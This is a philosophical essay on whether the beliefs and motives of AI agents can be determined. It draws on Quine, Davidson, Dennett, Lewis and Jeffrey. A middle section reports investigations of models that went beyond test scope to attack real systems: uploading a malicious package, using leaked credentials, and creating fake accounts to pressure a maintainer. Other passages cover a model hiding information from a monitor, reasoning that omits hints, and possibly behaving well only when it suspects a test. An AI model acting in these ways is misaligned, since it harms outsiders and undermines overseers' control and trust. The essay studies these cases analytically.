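Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, share Dennett's predictive view of belief and explain why it is harder to apply to language models than to animals. They treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. We can see what an animal does, and we can reasonably guess that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. So if a dog waits until its owner leaves the room before taking a sausage, we can infer something about what it believes.

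Nobody knows which drives a language model has, if any, so an interpreter must infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same behavior. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that every model wants to reduce its training loss to the claim that every animal wants to maximize its genetic fitness. Maximizing fitness may describe what shaped the animal, but we don't expect the animal to think about it.

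What a model says is also hard to separate from what it does. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the lake, we give more weight to his action than to his words. When a chatbot contradicts itself, both pieces of evidence are text, and it isn't obvious which one shows what it believes. Its beliefs also depend more on context than ours do. A prompt that describes a strange situation may change what the model believes, or it may only start a role play, and the two can look alike.

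Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This could be a plan to hide information from the monitor, or it could be an unthinking reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow.

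We have to change the situation to tell a plan from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably only learned that whining gets the door opened. Engineers could likewise tell the loan model that the monitor now penalizes critical language and see whether its summaries change.

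These difficulties are less serious for the purchasing agent than for a chatbot. The agent's instructions provide a first guess at what it wants, and because it spends money, its purchases can contradict the reasons it gives. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents for this reason, though they warn that behavior in realistic settings can usually be explained in more ways.

### Measuring what models want

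If a model's drives are unknown, one can try to measure them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes that they described in a sentence each. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

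P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time. No set of utilities can fit a model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Larger models fit this description better than smaller ones, and such cycles almost disappeared in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

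Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that results of this sort depend heavily on how the questions are asked. They studied surveys meant to measure a model's cultural values and found that small changes in the format of the questions could change the answers a great deal. They also re-examined the comparison of lives and argued that the ranking of countries depended on forcing the model to choose. The results changed when the model could also answer that the two outcomes were equal.

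The two findings are compatible. Suppose a shop assistant has to choose between identical boxes and always takes the one whose maker comes first in the alphabet. His choices are coherent, and we could fit utilities to them, but he doesn't value one box more than another. A model that has to choose between lives may likewise use a tie-breaking rule. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found is a real pattern by Dennett's test, since it shortens the description of thousands of answers. To support the claim that GPT-4o *wants* some people to live more than others, the ranking should also predict other behavior, such as how GPT-4o would divide a medical budget.

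### Whether a model's explanations help

The manager can also get evidence by asking the agent for its reasons. A good explanation should help her predict what the agent would do in other cases.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models and about 7,000 changed cases about health, business and ethics. A predictor had to guess what a model would answer in a changed case, with or without the model's explanation of its original answer. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

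gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 76 percent with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 20 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, so models seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were badly misleading.

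A second experiment is closer to the supplier case because the researchers knew the right answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between things such as apartments using randomly chosen weights for features such as light and quiet. They then asked it how much weight it gave each feature. Its answers correlated with the weights it had learned, although the training had never stated them, and became more accurate when the researchers trained it to report them.

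A model's written reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

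This does not contradict the finding that explanations help on average. Suppose the purchasing agent usually follows price, but on Tuesday it chose X because a note in the file described X as the company's favorite supplier. The explanation "because it was cheaper" would still help the manager predict most of the agent's orders. But it would be wrong about Tuesday's order, and she could find this out only by removing the note and running the order again.

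### Models that attacked real systems

In 2026 several language models attacked real computer systems during security tests, and investigators had to work out why. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data.

In one exercise, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. This was one of four incidents Anthropic assessed in September.

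In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), the attack did no real harm.

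What Mythos 5 did has two obvious readings. It may have believed that its targets were part of the simulation, and might have left people alone if it had known they were real. Or it may have given little weight to whether its targets were real. In its written reasoning, it usually called the setting a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted the first reading. In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

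Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognize the evidence. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI attack, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly written this in only three cases, or about 1 percent. It could recognize the evidence but mostly didn't, which also fits the first reading, since people who are sure of something often overlook signs that they are wrong.

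The next experiment distinguishes the readings better. Like the engineer in the two-by-two test, the investigators changed one consideration. They returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the added signs. If it had been going ahead because it believed the target was simulated, this much doubt should have made it go ahead less often.

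When the investigators added a blunter message, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. So whether the target was real had some effect on the model's behavior, but only once the model had no room left to doubt it.

AISI's replays are worse for the first reading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted its malicious code. They replaced the record of its work with a summary, as agents on long tasks routinely do, and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. From each summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with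 simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed run. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks much more than the facts about who would get hurt.

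Other results from Anthropic suggest the same thing. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Both models seem to have cared more about what the task permitted than about whether their targets were real.

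Timing may also explain why one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment when 16 edits did not in AISI's. Anthropic put its line in the result the model had just received, whereas AISI put its facts in a long summary, after which the model could continue for up to 50 turns. The two experiments also involved different attacks, so this is only a guess.

In AISI's experiment, the model's admission that an attack would harm someone and the attack itself are in different runs that begin from the same summary. If the reasons belong to a thread, no single thread contradicted itself by doing both. The runs still show what the model was disposed to do in the state they share, and the combination is familiar in people. A careless driver would agree, if asked, that children might be playing around the corner, but doesn't think of it as he takes the corner. Similarly, the models that Järviniemi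 and colleagues tested explicitly considered harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

A third reading combines the other two. Mythos 5 may have believed that its targets were simulated because this belief allowed it to continue. For instance, it noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every time a model used one, the justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern a form of motivated reasoning, and think that the likely motive was to complete the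 task.

What the model said about its situation also changed during the PyPI attack. Anthropic paused the record of the attack at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to the upload, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15 percent, and it later fell to almost zero. It jumped to about 40 percent after around action 1,690, when a summary replaced the detailed record for the second time. An interpreter therefore has to specify when Mythos 5 believed something, because any single answer for the whole run of 1,881 actions would be wrong about some part of it.

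Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to the simulation in its reasoning, the tool produced a description suggesting that the setting was real. The model may have had doubts it did not express, but the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The first reading fits another model better. When the test system shut down its target, an unreleased Anthropic research model went looking for the target on the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then broke into other organizations' systems, but stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. The investigators reran this last stage many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. It backed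 off every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was a simulation. What the model accepted about its environment clearly affected what it did, although its reading of the evidence was also biased toward continuing.

Good behavior can also be interpreted in more than one way. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to solve its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models may care more about outsiders or about the limits of the task. They may also have left the outsider alone to pass a test. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility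 Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

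## How far interpretation is indeterminate

More experiments might show why the newer models left outsiders alone. But W. V. Quine argued that some questions about what people mean and believe would stay open even if we knew all the relevant facts.

An interpretation is indeterminate if several rivals fit all the relevant facts, so that nothing makes one of them right. This differs from underdetermination, in which several rival theories fit the evidence but one of them may still be true.

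### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's two arguments for indeterminacy. His argument from below concerns single words. The linguist who heard "Gavagai!" as a rabbit ran past can test her guess that it means "rabbit" by asking "Gavagai?" and seeing whether the speaker agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when an owl is. For Quine, such dispositions to agree and disagree are all the evidence there can be about meaning.

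A colleague of hers translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", meaning a part, such as an ear or foot, that is still attached to a rabbit. Such a part is in view whenever a rabbit is, so this translation fits the speaker's answers just as well. But a rabbit is not one of its parts, so the translations conflict. Quine then appealed to his physicalism, the view that a question has no answer unless the physical facts fix one. He took the relevant physical facts to be facts about the speaker's behavior. Since these fit both translations, he concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to.

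Quine argues that the linguist cannot settle what "gavagai" means by asking the speaker, because she has to assume a translation of her own question. Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?", using a phrase she translates as "is the same as". The speaker says yes. An ear is not a foot, so on her translation "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit. But her colleague can translate the same phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as", and then his translation of "gavagai" fits the answers too.

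| She points to | Speaker's answer | Her translation of the question | Her colleague's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ear and a foot of one rabbit | Yes | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? |
| An ear of one rabbit and a foot of another | No | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? |

Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed this kind of objection further, but Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway argue that a translator can always make more adjustments, though the results may be complicated and odd. Quine accepted that we have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier, but he denied that these reasons make it the correct translation.

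The purchasing agent's tag "Q7" could raise the same problem. If every supplier makes exactly one offer, the tag might stand for the cheapest offer or for the supplier that made it. The manager has little reason to care which, because she learns the same thing about prices from it either way.

### From theories to translations

The debate about rabbits disappointed Quine, who preferred his argument from above. It begins with whole theories:

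1. Observations test a theory as a whole. If one of them conflicts with it, scientists can keep any part of the theory by changing another, such as an assumption about their instruments.
2. Different theories can therefore fit all possible observations. Call two of them A and B.
3. Two linguists who both accept A visit a speaker. They translate his sentences about what is in view by noting what prompts him to agree.
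4. One linguist concludes that he believes A, and the other that he believes B. Both conclusions fit everything he is disposed to say.
5. Because both linguists accept A, they agree about the physical facts. Their translations differ all the same.
6. If the physical facts leave a question open, it has no answer. So there is no fact about whether the speaker believes A or B.

With step 5, Quine meant to go beyond the ordinary underdetermination of science, which is all that Noam Chomsky saw in the argument.

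Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" doesn't change which whole sentences are true, since a rabbit is present exactly when a part of one is. The argument from above goes further, because a sentence might be true according to A and false according to B. Quine later doubted that theories fitting all the same observations could contradict each other. But he still counted them as rivals if nobody could convert one into the other sentence by sentence. The two linguists would then still ascribe different beliefs.

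Robert Kirk objects that the argument from above is not independent. It works only if the matches in step 3 are all the facts about translation and these facts don't single out one translation. If Quine takes this premise from the argument from below, he has only one argument. If he doesn't, the linguists may have overlooked a fact that would decide between A and B. Kirk seems to be right. Underdetermined theories make the example vivid, but the conclusion depends on how many facts Quine allows to count.

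Quine allows surprisingly few facts to bear on translation. His physicalism covers all physical facts, including those about the speaker's brain, yet his linguists consider only what the speaker is disposed to say. Davidson similarly restricted an interpreter to what someone could observe without instruments. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, suggests that other evidence could settle some of what this leaves open. For example, "drink" might have a separate meaning for alcoholic drinks, or it might have one general meaning that listeners narrow when someone says "I need a drink." If a speaker could lose one use of the word and keep the other, that would favor two meanings. But Gross finds it far from obvious that such evidence could settle what a word refers to.

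Engineers could run this sort of test on the purchasing agent, which might use "cheap" to mean low in price or poor in quality. They would still need an acceptable way to map its activations onto meanings. Sutter and colleagues showed that the same need arises when mapping activations onto algorithms.

### Shifted cities and blue emeralds

Davidson agreed with Quine that interpretation is indeterminate but thought this was harmless. In one of his examples, an interpreter says that "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and that "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

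We can do this with any rule f that pairs each thing with exactly one thing and never pairs two things with the same one. Suppose a name refers to a, and a predicate is true of the things in a set S. The new interpretation assigns f(a) to the name and f(S), the set of things paired with members of S, to the predicate. Then

f(a) is in f(S) if and only if a is in S,

so the sentence keeps its truth value. The interpreter only has to make the change throughout the language.

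In Davidson's other example, the choice of interpretation can change the truth value of a sentence. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds blue. One interpreter takes her word "blue" to mean green, so her belief is true but she uses the word unusually. Another takes "blue" to mean blue, so she uses the word normally but her belief is false. Her sentence "That emerald is blue" is therefore true on the first interpretation and false on the second. According to Davidson, nothing in the world shows which interpreter is right, as long as each applies the chosen interpretation consistently.

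More evidence would help in an extreme case. If she also calls grass blue and the sky green, she has probably swapped the two words. The example is more convincing for borderline shades, where either a slightly unusual meaning or a slight error would affect little else she says. Gross mentions a real case of Davidson's in which the choice was between "green" and "green or blueish".

With his comparison to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, Davidson meant to show that such choices are harmless. An interpreter keeps track of a person's attitudes with sentences, much as a scientist keeps track of temperatures with numbers. Nobody infers from the two scales that water has no definite freezing point. A simple formula converts one scale to the other:

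F = 1.8 × C + 32.

*A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes Davidson making the same point about how much a person values three options. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent these values, then −17, −2 and 13 represent them equally well. Each new number is 15 times the old one, minus 32. On both scales the middle option lies halfway between the others, so the person should be indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a coin for the other two. Davidson thinks indeterminacy shows only that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant."

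Ian Hacking objected that rival interpretations can lead to a contradiction. On one interpretation, "Alpha is a gavagai" is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit. On another, it is true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. Together, these imply that Alpha is a rabbit if and only if it is a squirrel, which is false. Davidson replied that the interpretations treat the sentence as belonging to different languages, just as "32 degrees" and "0 degrees" belong to different scales. Gross thinks this is a natural reply for someone who accepts indeterminacy, though it needs more development.

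Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig also objected that numbers can measure something in several ways only if they have more structure than the thing they measure. But an interpreter may speak the same language as her subject, and a language cannot have more structure than itself. Gross answers that they have not shown why the extra structure is necessary. The whole numbers are an example in his favor. If we match each of them with the next one up, we have matched them with themselves in a new way without changing the distances between them.

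The comparison with temperature therefore works well for "Rome". It also works for the emeralds if both interpreters expect the speaker to keep calling them blue and to behave in the same way otherwise.

### Brown and Jones on Ella

Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because two good interpretations need not make the same predictions. Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on the colors of dots, now interpret a woman named Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but they simplify the pattern in different ways, so they disagree about which of her actions are exceptions to it. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

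Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 predictions about her. Both are right 860 times and both are wrong 40 times. In the other 100 cases only one is right, and each is right in 50 of these, for a total of 910. If Brown were always right when they disagreed about food, Jones could improve by copying his predictions about food. Dennett imagines that there is no such pattern in their disagreements, so neither can learn anything from the other's successes.

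This is a stronger form of indeterminacy than a choice of scale. A forecaster who uses Fahrenheit and one who uses Celsius expect ice on the same mornings, and either can convert the other's forecast. No formula converts Brown's interpretation into Jones's, because Brown and Jones disagree about what will happen, including something as important as whether Ella lives. Even so, according to Dennett, there need not be a deeper fact that makes one interpretation the true description of her beliefs.

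If Ella does kill herself, Jones can count this as noise in his pattern. Brown treated his own wrong prediction about whether she would order steak or lobster the same way, so Jones isn't making a special excuse. But some interpretations are plainly wrong, such as one that holds up only if Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates.

On Dennett's view, a closer look at the moments before the act would not settle whether Brown's or Jones's interpretation is right. He grants that the evidence would favor Brown in those last seconds, and that someone with enough detail might have predicted the act earlier. But that person would be using the physical or design stance, and Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore such details in return for easier predictions. Similar warning signs would presumably also appear just before Brown's mistaken predictions failed.

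This shows that late evidence would not make Brown's interpretation of Ella the better one overall. It doesn't show that her final intention was indeterminate. If she acted deliberately and knew what would happen, Jones should agree that she intended to die and treat that intention as an exception to his pattern. It is harder to say whether she already intended to die a week earlier, when her behavior still fit both interpretations.

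Dennett says only that such ties are possible, and that one interpretation may well win in many cases. Two analysts who disagree about the purchasing agent's goals could probably break more ties than Brown and Jones, because they can rerun the agent on thousands of invented offers, but even that many tests would not guarantee that one interpretation wins.

Even interpretations that give all the same predictions might differ. In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are errors. In his view, the question of which program it really runs has no answer. Similarly, one analyst could call an expensive order a mistake by an agent that wants to save money, while another could call it a correct order by an agent with a more complicated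 goal.

### What history can settle

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that Dennett allows too much indeterminacy because he looks only at how a creature is disposed to behave now. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she argues that nothing behaves rationally in detail by accident. When we expect a creature to keep acting rationally, we assume that natural selection or learning designed it to do so. What selection favored is usually a definite fact about the past, even if little evidence of it survives.

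Millikan accepts that selection leaves some questions open. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, the signal from its eye to its tongue may mean that there is a fly, or that there is food. But uncertainty about exactly how to describe the frog's target doesn't allow us to reinterpret everything else in its nervous system.

This approach could help with the purchasing agent, since a company may keep full records of its training. Suppose its trainers based rewards on invoices and never looked at emissions. The training then favored low prices, even if the cheapest supplier was always also the cleanest. But an agent may acquire a goal its trainers did not intend, and we can't tell from past rewards why it acted as it did on Tuesday. An interpretivist who relied on this history would also have to give up the view that a system's dispositions are enough to settle what it wants.

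### Lewis's constraints

A different way to reduce indeterminacy is to demand more of a correct interpretation. David Lewis took this approach. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts with all the physical facts about Karl and lists six constraints on what we may ascribe to him. They can be adapted to the purchasing agent:

| Constraint | What it requires of Karl | What it might require of the agent |
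|---|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and wants roughly what we would, given his life and evidence | It believes the price list it received |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Ordering from X serves something it wants |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say what is true in his language, and expects others to do the same | It calls X cheaper only if it believes X is cheaper |
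| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules | "Cheaper" means the same for every supplier |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | Unless it has a reason to hide the fact, it will say that X is cheaper when asked |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | A belief recorded with the tag "Q7" is the same belief when stated in English |

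Lewis thinks Davidson relies too heavily on what people say. Lewis would first work out Karl's attitudes from everything Karl does, and then what Karl's words mean. This could help with the emeralds. If the speaker sorts them with grass and not with sapphires, she presumably believes they are green, and we can use this to translate her word "blue".

He grants that the constraints may leave the meanings of the parts of sentences open, as in the rabbit example. He also grants that when no interpretation meets every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief may be indeterminate in this way. But he denies that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still ascribe different beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints."

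Lewis calls this a credo, and it is closer to that than to an argument, since he would not let any example count against it. It also doesn't rule out the case of Ella. Brown and Jones each treat some of her actions as noise, so neither interpretation is perfect, and the tie between them may be the kind of compromise Lewis accepts. Language models that attack a target in one run and object to the attack in another are unlikely to have a perfect interpretation either.

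In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says that if the interpretations tied for best conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We may then ascribe to him only the attitudes that all of these interpretations include or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them includes. Suppose two equally good interpretations of the purchasing agent include a desire to save money, but only one also includes a desire to cut emissions. The cautious policy would credit the agent only with wanting to save money.

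Lewis also argues that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. Suppose that in one model of calculator, a hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective calculator of that model, the state may have unusual effects, but it still stores the same number. Similarly, we could interpret an odd activation in the purchasing agent by what it does in other copies of the agent. But the agent's kind might include every copy with the same weights or only those with the same instructions, and Lewis accepts that such choices can add to the indeterminacy.

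In the early 1980s Lewis added another constraint in response to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that there are countless ways to assign references to the words of even an ideal theory that would make the theory true. He said that adding a further constraint doesn't help, because the words that state it can be reinterpreted in the same way. Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural ones. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes this as a requirement in addition to fitting what speakers say.

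The standard example uses "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and we apply the word before a certain time, or blue and we apply it afterward. Nothing a speaker does before that time shows whether her word "green" means green or grue. On Lewis's view, her word means green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. He could likewise prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part".

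This is a reasonable answer to Putnam, because a property's naturalness is supposed to be a fact about the world, not another sentence to interpret. But Lewis treats it as a basic fact for some properties, so anyone who doubts that the world has such divisions will reject his solution. Natural properties also help only a little in the manager's case. They may rule out a desire for low prices until Friday and high prices afterward, but neither low prices nor low emissions seems so much more natural than the other that we could tell from naturalness alone what the agent wants.

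### Three things that might be indeterminate

These arguments could put different parts of the manager's question in doubt. It might be indeterminate what the agent's states are about, which attitudes it has, or which of those attitudes moved it to choose X.

| Argument or example | What its states are about | Which attitudes it has | Which attitude moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit parts and "Rome" | Yes | Only by changing what they are about | No |
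| Quine's argument from above | Yes | Yes, for beliefs | No |
| Blue emeralds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ella | Not directly | Yes | Only if it is unclear whether it had the attitude |

The "Rome" argument changes what the agent's states are about without changing what they do. We can imagine the suppliers in a circle and take each supplier's name to refer to the next supplier along. If we reinterpret "cheaper", "cleaner" and "order from" to match, every sentence the agent writes keeps its truth value. A belief about X's price becomes a belief about X's neighbor, but it is still the same internal state, so the change doesn't affect whether that belief moved the agent.

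Ascribing attitudes raises a further problem, because a change to the meaning, belief or desire we ascribe can be offset by changes to the others. Suppose the agent writes that X is the cheapest supplier although the list shows a lower price elsewhere. It might be including delivery costs in "cheapest", it might have misread the list, or it might want the manager to approve the order. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, reports John Collins's point that, on Davidson's approach, it can even be indeterminate whether the meaning, the belief or the desire is the indeterminate one.

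If there is no fact about whether the agent wants to cut emissions, there is no fact that this desire moved it. To that extent, indeterminacy about its attitudes makes its motivating reason indeterminate too. But this doesn't cover the case the manager asked about, in which the agent clearly has both beliefs and both desires. Even an undisputed list of its attitudes, like the thought log Chalmers proposed, would not settle which of them moved it.

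Lewis's constraints don't settle that question either. Rationalization requires the agent's attitudes to give the agent a good reason for ordering from X, and here they give it two such reasons. So there might be no fact about which reason the agent acted on, even if radical indeterminacy never arises. There might also be such a fact even if Quine is right about "gavagai".

Anyone who thinks there is no such fact therefore needs another argument, and must decide which facts count. If only the agent's behavior counts, the argument can use the price-first and side-by-side networks, which place the same orders although emissions play a part in only one of them. If inner workings count as well, these two networks have different reasons, and the argument needs a network in which price and emissions cannot be separated even by looking inside it. Ramsey and colleagues said that the propositions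 stored in Network A cannot be separated in this way, but whether the same is true of a given purchasing agent depends on how that agent works.

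## Two exact models of the trade-off between beliefs and goals

An interpreter who changes the beliefs she ascribes to the purchasing agent can often still make sense of its choices by changing the desires she ascribes to it as well. Two mathematical models show how far these changes can go, which the examples of the blue emeralds and of Ella do not. One comes from a theory of rational choice that Davidson drew on, and the other from research on how machines might learn what people want.

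### Jeffrey's theory of preference

In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treats beliefs and desires as attitudes to the same propositions. Each proposition A has a probability P(A), which is how confident the agent is that A is true, and a value V(A), which is how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. Actions are propositions too, such as "I order from X", and the agent prefers the one with the highest value.

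Many other theories start from final outcomes whose values do not depend on what the agent believes. Jeffrey's theory has no such outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. If A and B cannot both be true, the rule is

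V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

If a swim without cramp is worth 10, a swim with cramp is worth −20, and one swim in ten leads to cramp, then the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some P and V will fit them. One condition is that "A or B" never ranks above both A and B, or below both. But other pairs fit the same preferences equally well. From any P and V we can calculate a new pair:

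P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

We can choose a, b, c and d freely as long as ad − bc is positive and cV + d is positive for every proposition. For a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "X is cheaper or it isn't", cV + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The preferences stay the same because

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)].

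Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive, so A is better than B on the new values exactly when it was better on the old ones.

### News about next year's prices

Suppose the agent is waiting to hear what X will charge next year. The price may fall, rise or stay the same, and if it stays the same the boxes may be brown or white. The table starts with these four pieces of news, all equally likely, and applies the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

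| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Same price, brown boxes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Same price, white boxes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Price rises | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

On the first interpretation, the agent thinks a fall and a rise are equally likely, and a rise is as bad as a fall is good. On the second, it thinks a fall is three times as likely as a rise, but a rise is three times as bad as a fall is good.

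To check a combined option, take the news that the price will either fall or stay the same with brown boxes. Its old value is (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.5. Its new value is (0.375 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.625 = 0.4, which matches the formula for V′, 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. On both interpretations, the combined news ranks below a certain fall and above no change.

The agent's preferences do reveal some of its probabilities. Broome describes a test of whether the agent thinks two incompatible, equally good prospects are equally likely. We join each of them by "or" to the same third prospect, which must be better or worse than they are. If the agent is indifferent between the two combinations, it thinks the original prospects are equally likely. Brown and white boxes at the same price pass this test, and they remain equally likely under every permitted transformation. The test cannot compare a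 fall with a rise, because they are not equally good.

The LessWrong post *probability is real and value is complex* explains the transformation geometrically. It represents each proposition as a point with coordinates P and P × V. If A and B are incompatible, adding their coordinates gives the point for "A or B". The transformation changes the axes but preserves these sums. A comment on the post compares this with finance, where the same prices can fit different probabilities. A trader may pay a lot for insurance against a crash because she thinks a crash is likely, or because she would need the money more in a crash.

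### What would fix the probabilities

The range of permitted interpretations depends on how good or bad things can get for the agent. In the example, c can be any number between −1 and 1. At c = 0.9, the agent thinks a fall is 19 times as likely as a rise, but a rise has a value of −10. If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could get, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative. With c = 0, the probabilities cannot change, and the new values are aV + b with a positive a, which only changes the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But a purchasing agent can hardly save more than its whole budget, so its values may well have limits.

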